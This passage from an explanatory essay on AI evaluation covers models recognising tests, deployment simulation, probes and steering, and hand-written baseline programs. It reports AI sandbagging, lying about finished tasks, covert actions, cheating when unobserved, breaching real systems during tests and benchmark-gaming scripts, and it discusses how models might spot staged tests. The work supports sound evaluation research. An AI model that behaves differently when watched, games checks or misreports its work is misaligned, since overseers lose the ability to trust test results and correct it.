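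The model classified 5% of real conversations as tests. Some of these mistakes are understandable because the users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments, and their messages looked like test questions.

Measured rates of test awareness also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. A scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) gives the remark "this seems like a test" 5 points and "this is likely a test" 6. A study that counted only scores of 6 and above would report less awareness than one that also counted 5s, even from identical transcripts, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

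#### Probing activations

A *probe* is a simple calculation that looks for a property in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If a(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x, the probe's direction is

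v = average of [a(real-use prompt) − a(test prompt)]

and the score of any new prompt is

s(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

The dot product measures how far the activations lie along that direction, so a lower score means the prompt looks more like a test.

Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe could distinguish real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In all six open models they tried, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe scored above 0.7 at the network's best layer.

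This accuracy is modest, and choosing the best layer inflates it. The questions in an honesty test also differ in style from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly be detecting style. A randomly chosen direction did worse, so it is unlikely that just any direction would have worked, but this comparison does not show whether the probe detects style or the model's recognition of a test.

The models almost never mentioned a test. A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like than on others. The correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's ratings never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the correlation for a random direction.

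Commercial models show a similar gap. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model stated awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while signs of awareness appeared in its activations alone in 6.5%. Another Anthropic technique, which translates activations into text, found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had said nothing about a test. A tester who reads only the reasoning will probably underestimate how often a model recognises a test, though there is no independent record of what the model recognised to check the probes against.

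### Whether larger models are more aware

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to measure evaluation awareness in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It reported that awareness rises with model size along a power law, which would let researchers forecast the awareness of future models.

Manek (2026) disputes this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He points out that the earlier study typically included only one or two sizes from each model family, which could hide ups and downs within a family. His study covered 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2.

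| Model | Parameters | Probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

Neither family improves steadily with size, and Gemma 2 gets worse with size on both measures. Manek's results are good evidence against a universal law but weak evidence about the largest commercial models, which are newer and were trained differently.

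A model's training, as well as its size, affects how well it recognises tests. Heidari and colleagues had access to several stages of the Olmo models and found that a basic version could already separate tests from real use to some extent. This ability improved after the developers trained the model on example answers, and then stayed about level.

Awareness of being tested has risen across three recent commercial releases from OpenAI. In results that OpenAI published, Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of awareness in the reasoning of GPT-5.5 in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Three models from one company are too few to establish a general trend, but developers use this kind of test when they decide on a release.

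### What awareness does to behaviour

Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 included one for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave the model questions it could answer and a reason to do badly, which was that a high score might lead the developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. In one version, where the model had an incentive to score below 50%, it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, the reasoning in 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model was aware of being tested, and in some it identified the exercise as a sandbagging test. When Apollo left out the incentive, 0% of the samples showed such signs.

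OpenAI calls the behaviour reassuring but warns against reading too much into it. An honest model would answer correctly, and so would a dishonest one that had recognised the test. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, accuracy in that group would have been about 99.2%. The high accuracy therefore did not depend on awareness the model expressed, although it could have depended on awareness it did not express.

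GPT-5.5 also misbehaved openly, so greater awareness of being tested evidently did not make it behave well in every test. When Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, it lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

#### Changing the reasoning

Researchers get stronger evidence when they change a model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information. Removing reasoning about tests raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. For this model and these tests, awareness made the results look better.

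A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task with a planted opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a different task, where the flaws were accidental instead of planted. Its low overall cheating rate on peralice's benchmark may therefore reflect better recognition of planted temptations as well as greater honesty. The work took a few days and made the comparison on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

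Suggesting to a model that it may be watched can have a similar effect. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas and a rule that told them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor the answers. Averaged over 32 values, the increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. The wording of the rule varied with the value, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the value.

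#### When awareness makes a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen found that six models were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The usual fear is the reverse, that models will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. OpenAI cites the study, which is described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

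The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the result. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for an injected instruction and ignored it.

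This account is plausible, but the situations that were easiest to understand may also have been the easiest to handle. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. Other evidence also suggests that models often misjudge a test. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model was completely wrong about the evaluation's purpose in roughly 70% of the samples in which it tried to game the evaluation.

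A tester therefore cannot work out which way to correct a score from a count of how often the model shows awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined the model's activations during automated audits, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, the activations showed that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema finds almost nothing in the report about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

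### Rebuilding tests from real use

Testers can avoid many of the clues that reveal a test by starting from real material. Williams and colleagues use a method they call *deployment simulation*. They take conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details and delete everything after a chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for misbehaviour. The user's words are genuine, so they contain none of the signs of an invented scenario.

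GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, and 5.38% of real ones. Suppose that half of its conversations were tests and that it misbehaved only in those it classified as real. With traditional scheming tests, which it recognised 99.99% of the time, only about 1 in 10,000 of the conversations it classified as real would be tests, so it would almost never misbehave in a test. With simulated conversations, about half of those it classified as real would be tests, so its classification would give it no useful information.

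OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast common misbehaviour fairly well. Across several GPT-5 models, predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, but it was more accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed most.

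Rare failures are a more serious limit. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model the chance to do something terrible, which is partly why they don't look like safety tests. A tester can add a temptation, but that may make the conversation look staged again.

OpenAI has tried to get round this by building evaluations from incidents in which a model working on long tasks inside the company misbehaved. It reports that improving the model on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use. Ivanov claims to have built tests for scheming that are indistinguishable from real data, but this is his own assessment of his method.

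#### Agents and realism filters

An agent's work is harder to replay than a conversation. The new model may open a file that the old one ignored or send a new request, and something has to supply a believable answer. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

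They then used another model as a filter for realism. It saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The filter was GPT-5.4, and the team tuned the simulation against it over eight rounds, so a stronger or merely different model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI later warned, Infobae reports, that inconsistencies in the imitated tools can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations, and that warning applies here too.

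### Changing activations and the case for white-box access

A tester with access to a model's internals can weaken the model's recognition of a test without changing the test. *Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations, or suppressing one, while it runs. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the "test" side of their probe's direction, the average score for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects the models' stated awareness, even though it predicts it poorly.

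Anthropic has steered in the other direction, suppressing patterns linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the models look somewhat safer than they were. But strong steering can also damage a model. At some strengths, one model in Heidari and colleagues' study returned empty answers. A rise in misbehaviour is convincing only if the model otherwise works normally and equally strong steering in an unrelated direction has no such effect.

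Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that these techniques have made white-box access necessary for tests of deception and loss of control. It reasons that recent models recognise tests, sometimes without saying so, and that this can change their behaviour. An outsider who sees only outputs can neither detect nor remove awareness that the model doesn't mention. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to see the model's full reasoning and activations, train it further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a version steered to reduce awareness, Apollo wants outsiders to get an equivalent. Test awareness adds a specific reason to the general case for wider access, because it undermines the results that black-box access provides.

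Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the organisation's evaluations were unreliable.

Apollo goes too far when it says that evaluators must assume that awareness always materially affects black-box results. Deployment simulation needs no access to activations, and GPT-5.2 hardly distinguished it from real use. But the best conversations to replay in a simulation are private. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders therefore need the developer's help to use the best available version of either remedy. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it is one of the organisations that would get access.

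In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that provide some of that access. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations may work with unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The human substitution test

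Better disguises may not be enough if models become good at looking for tests. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* suggests asking whether an evaluation would still work if the model were replaced with a competent, strategic person who knows that evaluation is possible and may have aims of their own.

A test that people recognise as a test would still work for a translator taking a French exam, who has no reason to hide a knowledge of French. It would work less well for a financial adviser who knows which month the firm reviews its advice, and it would hardly work at all for finding out whether an employee will steal. Companies use cameras, audits and rules that require two signatures to prevent theft, rather than relying on an honesty test. Countries similarly rely on courts, elections and term limits to guard against corruption, rather than testing politicians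 for it and then giving them unlimited power.

The essay distinguishes *measurement* from *oversight*. Measurement is testing how good a system is at something, such as translation or programming, and it usually works because the system has no reason to hide the ability. Oversight is testing whether it is safe to deploy the system or give it more freedom, so the evaluation has to work even if the system has a reason to cheat. The same test can serve either purpose. For example, a hacking test is measurement if a security company is using it to choose the best model to buy, and oversight if a high score would stop the release.

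The essay acknowledges that the comparison with people is imperfect. Evaluating a model is easier in some ways, because researchers can inspect its internals, run the same test thousands of times without the model remembering it, and control what it knows about its situation. But a model might notice statistical patterns or odd timings that a person would miss, and copies of a model might coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment.

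The argument also assumes a model that can recognise a test, may want something different from the tester and can adjust its behaviour accordingly. According to the essay, sufficiently capable AI should meet these conditions by default, but it does not say when. Present models meet them unevenly. They often recognise tests, but the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study frequently misjudged the purpose, and GPT-5.5 lied in a test where honesty would have made it look better. Current safety tests can still catch misbehaviour. The argument applies more strongly to inferring from a clean result that a model is safe, and that inference becomes weaker as models meet all three conditions more fully.

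The essay recommends relying more on continuous monitoring, independent oversight and incident reporting. These are harder to game than a single test, though the essay says they are also imperfect.

### The price and hazards of realism

A short question about holiday destinations needs little background, and a tester can invent all of it, but an agent that runs a research project needs files, colleagues, recent news and tools that respond sensibly. *Entanglement*, a companion essay, conjectures that any important task requires a lot of information about the surrounding world. If so, the most important tests are also the hardest to make convincing.

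*The Argument*, from the same series, points out that the tester has to keep every detail consistent because a single mistake can reveal the test to the model. Suppose an agent's task involves 200 calls to simulated tools, and each response has a 0.5% chance of containing a noticeable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the whole task contains none is 0.995^200, or about 37%. To raise this to 90%, the tester would have to cut the flaw rate roughly tenfold, to about 0.05%.

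A strategic model might not need to find a mistake to tell a test from a real situation. It could estimate how much the situation would cost to stage, and conclude that it was real if no tester would spend that much. For example, testers can afford to fake a company with a week of consistent email, but probably not a stock exchange that responds to the agent's trades, with matching news coverage. Testers could restrict what the model can find out, though this also makes the situation less like the work they want to learn about.

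Connecting the agent to real systems would provide convincing detail with little effort, but its mistakes would also affect those systems. Williams and colleagues rejected this option for unreleased models because a test could cause the leaks and damage it was meant to predict.

Even tests that developers meant to isolate have caused harm. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

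Williams and colleagues tested agents using a compromise in which the simulator can read information from real services, but the agent's changes affect only a copy. This removes much of the danger but requires old versions of the code, records of past tool use and staff to maintain the setup. A developer already has most of these, but an outside tester would have to ask for them.

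## Hand-written programs as test takers

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a hand-written program treats a test and real work alike unless its author wrote it to do otherwise, which anyone with the code can check. When such a program scores well, the tester can find out exactly how, and so learn what the test rewards. If a trivial program does well, the test is probably flawed. A good program sets a standard that a model has to beat to be worth its cost.

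Psychologists have long reasoned in a similar way about animals. Under Morgan's principle, as Cherep and colleagues describe it, nobody should attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Likewise, if ten lines of code can pass a test of planning, passing it is weak evidence that a model can plan.

### How a program takes the test

As with the login repair, a script can take the model's place because the scorer checks only the result. In longer tasks, the harness sends the script each new observation, and the script returns an action. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual arena for recreating experiments from animal psychology. The simulated animal can be controlled by any Python program that returns one action for each observation, or by a person using a keyboard.

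The programs that testers use as baselines range from a single line to many thousands.

| Program | How it works | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Does nothing** | Ends the task at once | The scorer rewards inaction |
| **Random choice** | Picks answers or actions by chance | Luck is enough to pass |
| **Fixed rules** | Follows a few simple instructions | The tasks need little more than those rules |
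| **Exhaustive search** | Tries every possible answer | The tasks are small enough to solve without insight |
| **Specialised solver** | Uses methods designed for the problem | The tasks are solvable, and existing software may be cheaper than a model |

### Doing nothing

τ-bench tests whether agents can serve the customers of an airline or a shop. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, check the rules and refuse. The scorer checks that the database ends in the correct state and, in some tasks, that the agent's reply contains certain text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that never looked at the request.

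Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful. Suppose that 38 of 100 tasks call for a refusal and 62 call for action, and an agent passes 35. It might have completed 35 of the tasks that call for action and wrongly granted every forbidden request, or it might have refused almost everybody. Both give the same total, so a tester should report the two kinds of task separately.

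Repeating the tasks to measure reliability makes the problem worse. The do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, so it still scores 38% when an agent has to pass every attempt at a task. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt at each task would beat it on a single attempt, but would pass two attempts in a row only 36% of the time.

Other faults need different scripts to expose them:

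- **Sending everything.** Some τ-bench tasks check only whether the reply contains the right text. An agent that does nothing except output the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.
- **Replacing the tests.** SWE-Lancer, a set of software tasks, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone can list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. An agent that replaces the tests with one that always passes scores 100% without doing any of the work.
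- **Returning a constant.** KernelBench checks code for graphics processors by running it on random inputs. One task is to calculate relu(x − 2), which is x − 2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always zero, so a program that always returns zero passes.

Even if the do-nothing agent scores zero on a test, the test can have other faults. The agent scored 0% on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, but about 12% of the reference answers in a sample of 500 were wrong.

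A script that does nothing costs very little to run because it uses no tokens. Zhu and colleagues recommend running one, and also making a comparison with people or other non-AI test takers. Six of the ten benchmarks they assessed reported human results, but only GAIA, a test for general assistants, reported results for anything like a trivial program, which used a search engine.

Inaction is sometimes the right behaviour, especially in tests of propensities. A program that does nothing would get a perfect score on a test of whether agents resort to blackmail. This is not a fault in the test, but it shows that a useless agent can score well. A tester who wants to know whether an agent is both safe and useful has to include tasks that require it to act.

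### Random choice

A program that chooses at random shows how well a test taker can do by luck. For a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the tester can calculate the program's expected score, 25%, without running it. For more complicated tests, the tester usually has to run the program.

In one Animal-AI task, a tree in the middle of the arena drops ten pieces of food, and the animal has to collect them all before its health runs out. The amount of food an aimless animal would find depends on the size of the arena, how the food rolls and how the animal moves. Voudouris and colleagues estimated this by running a random agent that picks one of nine actions with equal probability, repeats it for about five steps and then picks again.

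The number of times a random agent repeats each action affects its score. An agent that chose a new action at every step would often undo its last movement and stay near its starting point, while one that repeats each action for several steps covers more ground. The same task can therefore have several "chance" scores, and beating the weakest random agent proves very little. The Animal-AI software lets testers adjust how long the agent repeats an action and which actions it favours.

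### Fixed rules

Voudouris and colleagues also wrote a rule-based agent for the food task. It uses 45 imaginary rays, spread across the 60 degrees in front of it, to detect what each ray hits and how far away that is. The agent heads for any food it detects. If it gets stuck, it moves forwards while turning left or right at random until it is free.

The researchers compared the hand-written rules with two systems that had learned the task from images over a million training steps. One of them, Dreamer-v3, has 200 million adjustable parameters. Across 100 attempts each, the rules and both learning systems did better than the random agent. The difference between the rules and Dreamer-v3 was not statistically significant, although this does not prove they were equally good. A high score on this task is therefore evidence that a system can steer towards food, which a few rules can also do, but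 little evidence of anything more sophisticated.

The best-known rule-based program in AI is probably ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It looks for keywords in what the user types and replies with a stock phrase or with the user's own words turned into a question. Jones and Bergen have used ELIZA as a baseline in several versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with an unseen partner and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine.

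In *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (2024), each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time, GPT-4 54% and real people 67%. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and a machine at once and had to pick the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of character. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, without such instructions, 21%.

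ELIZA's results show that a program with no understanding of the conversation can fool a fifth of its judges, so a score that low does not by itself show that a machine understands the conversation. The results also suggest that the test measures something other than general ability, since GPT-4o can do a great deal that ELIZA cannot. GPT-4o may have scored low because judges have learned to recognise the helpful, polished style of a chatbot, which ELIZA lacks.

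### Exhaustive search

Some tests have so few possible answers that a program can try them all. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A short script can check them all almost instantly and solve every puzzle that has a solution. A simple harness raised a model's success rate on this puzzle to 74%, which is a real improvement but still worse than the script.

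Search programs can also show how much harder one version of a test is than another. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the test taker rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tasks for language models, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so a program can examine every one. A more recent test has problems with up to 477 blocks, which have more than 10^1,000 possible arrangements. That is too many for any computer to search, so a program needs a method that doesn't examine every arrangement.

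### A specialised program for NetHack

NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and tries to bring back an amulet. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so a program cannot win by memorising a map. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps. In 2021, a competition at the AI conference NeurIPS accepted both hand-written programs and agents that had learned to play. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

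Hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network category, which relied heavily on hand-written rules and used its network mainly for fighting. AutoAscend keeps a record of the dungeon and switches between strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing. Its rules are very specific. For example, it eats fresh corpses if they are safe, then rations if it is hungry. It prays if it is fainting, but never twice within 500 turns.

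The neural agents would have looked more impressive without the hand-written programs for comparison. The agents' best median score was almost five times that of an earlier neural baseline, but the hand-written programs scored much higher still on the same task.

However, even the winner's median score of 5,300 was only just above beginner level, and no entry came close to winning the game. The lowest possible winning score is 12,200, and people who win score almost 7 million on average. A specialised program shows that a certain score is achievable, but much higher scores may be possible.

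Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded AutoAscend's games, including the strategy it was following at each moment, and trained neural networks to imitate it. Their best agent raised the median score of fully neural agents by 25% but still scored below AutoAscend, and larger networks and more data did not close the gap. They put the programs' lead in the 2021 competition at more than fourfold, rather than nearly threefold, perhaps because they excluded agents that mixed rules with neural networks.

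### Planners and language models

Comparisons with planning software are more relevant to current language models because researchers have repeated them as the models improved. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Suppose a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London. One file describes the possible actions, such as loading, driving and unloading, and when each is allowed. A second file describes where the truck and package are now and where the package should end up. The planner returns a list of actions, and a separate program can check that the list works.

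In 2024, the comparison clearly favoured planners. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models against Fast Downward, a well-known planner. Fast Downward solved every problem, taking 0.12 seconds on average on a personal computer. The o1 models did not solve every problem, and the experiments with them cost more than $4,000. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) argues that such comparisons should report efficiency, cost and guarantees as well as accuracy.

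#### Accuracy

By 2026, the best language models had caught up with hand-written planners on accuracy. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared the two on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 from each of eight types of planning problem. Any valid plan counted, however long. The planners had 30 minutes for each task, and the models could not use tools. The tasks came in two versions, one with meaningful names such as "drive" and one with every name replaced by random letters.

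| Test taker | Solved with meaningful names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, a lead of 3 percentage points. If their results on the same tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±5 points, so the lead could easily be due to the choice of tasks. The lead also depends on the choice of problem types. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks in Childsnack, a problem about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without Childsnack, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. On Rovers, the planner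 solved 31 tasks and Gemini solved 16.

A user with three planners could run all of them on every task. This would have solved at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner's result on each type of problem. The results support the claim that the best models now rival good planners, but they are weak evidence that models are better.

The random names are a useful control because they make no difference to a planner, which treats every name as an arbitrary label. If a model's score falls, the original names must have been helping it. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with random names, and DeepSeek-R1 about two-fifths fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, although it used far more reasoning.

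Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that, even with random names, it regularly recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, so memories of similar problems could have helped it. On those four types, it solved a total of 7 fewer tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, and it also solved 7 fewer on the four types it never recognised. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that recognition kept its score high.

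#### Time, cost and guarantees

The planners still need far fewer computing resources than the models. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised processors, and Corrêa and colleagues report that the models used orders of magnitude more time and energy. A company that already has its problem in the right format would therefore be better off with a planner than with a model of the same accuracy.

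A correctly written planner also guarantees that its plans are valid, while a model's plan may contain a mistake and has to be checked. Corrêa and colleagues ran every model's plan through a validator. Planners keep a large advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan, because a validator can confirm that a plan works but not that it is the shortest.

The ban on tools was right for testing whether models can plan by themselves, but it makes the comparison less relevant to a customer, because an agent with computer access could run a planner and use its answer. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), which compared nine language models with Fast Downward, concluded that the models were promising but needed to work with a classical planner to perform consistently.

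### Equal scores and different robustness

A program can match a learning system's score and behave very differently when conditions change. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found this with their fixed-rhythm walking program. Its target position for joint i of a simulated robot at time t is

a_i · sin(θ(t) + φ_i) + b_i

where a_i is the size of the movement, b_i its centre and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θ(t) advances at one speed while the leg swings and another while it pushes against the ground. The program could therefore calculate every movement before the robot takes its first step.

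On five standard walking and swimming tasks, this program scored about as well as PPO, a common learning method with roughly 800 times as many parameters, and below SAC, one of the strongest methods. Raffin and colleagues then ran two more tests, which revealed differences that the original scores had not. When they disturbed a sensor, the program's score did not change, since it uses no sensors, while PPO's fell somewhat and SAC's fell sharply. When they pushed the robot at random, the program's score fell too, because it could not detect the pushes.

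The ranking even reversed on a real robot about the size of a cat:

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Fixed rhythm | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned to send rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but hardly moved the real robot and could have damaged its motors. The fixed-rhythm program kept about two-thirds of its simulated speed on the real robot. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual precautions, such as varying the simulation during training, so the result does not show that learning methods in general fail on real robots. In the noise experiment, a version of SAC trained with a noisy sensor learned to ignore that sensor and coped much better.

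Cherep and colleagues mention a similar case, in which Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to switching its motors fully on or fully off. The restricted controller matched ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks, although such abrupt switching can damage a real machine. In both cases, researchers found the difference by examining the actions or changing the conditions, which did not require looking inside a neural network. A simple program is useful in such experiments because its author can predict which changes should affect it.

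### Limits of the comparison

A program's score partly reflects what its author knows about the test. Raffin and colleagues chose a rhythmic movement because they knew walking is rhythmic, and adjusted its settings on the same tasks they used for scoring. The NetHack programs contained their authors' knowledge of the game, and some entries exploited the rules of the competition. The ranking used the median score, which gave entrants a reason to focus on weak characters. Some agents stayed on the safe upper levels, where they often starved, and some stopped playing once they had enough points. Hambro and colleagues note that higher scores usually go with better play, but these tactics would not help win the game.

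In the extreme case, a program could contain a list of every question and its answer, an idea that the philosopher Ned Block used in an argument about intelligence. Newly generated tasks prevent this, as in NetHack and the planning study, but the program can still draw on its programmer's general knowledge of the problem. The work of acquiring that knowledge is easy to overlook, since Fast Downward's 0.12 seconds does not include the years that researchers spent developing planners. That work matters a great deal to someone who needs a program for a new kind of problem, though hardly at all to someone who can download an existing planner. A language model can often attempt the new problem straight away.

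For many realistic tasks, such as repairing arbitrary faults in arbitrary software or advising a customer on an unusual contract, nobody can write a short program that does the job. Testers can still use trivial programs to check the scorer, but they need another standard of good performance, usually human performance.

Giving a program the task in a form it can use may also change the task. A planner cannot read "get this package to London by truck". Somebody first has to decide which facts matter and express them in a formal language, which may be the hardest part of the job. A planner that beats a model on formal tasks may therefore still be unable to replace it in an office. In the Animal-AI food task, the rule-based agent received a list of objects and distances detected by rays, while the learning systems had to work from images. This made foraging easier for the rule-based agent but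 put it at a disadvantage in another task, which involved pressing a button. The rays could detect the button but not its colour, and only the colour showed which side to press.

According to Cherep and colleagues, Voelcker and colleagues found that the scores and ranking of standard learning methods could differ between two supposedly equivalent versions of a task. A tester who has to translate a task for a program can check for such an effect by giving the model both the original and the translated version.

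A program's success does not show that a model used the same method. A do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, but the GPT-4o agent may have got its points by reading the rules and refusing politely, and its score would be the same either way. In the planning study, Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and building the required stacks from scratch. Corrêa and colleagues learned this from the model's reasoning, because any valid plan gets the same mark.

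## People as test takers

When nobody can write a program that does a task, testers usually compare the model with people. The result depends on which people they choose. A student, a contractor and the developer who maintains the code would get very different scores on the same login repairs, and each would score higher with more time or better tools. A claim that a model has reached "human level" means little unless it specifies who the people were and what time and tools they had.

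### Making a human baseline

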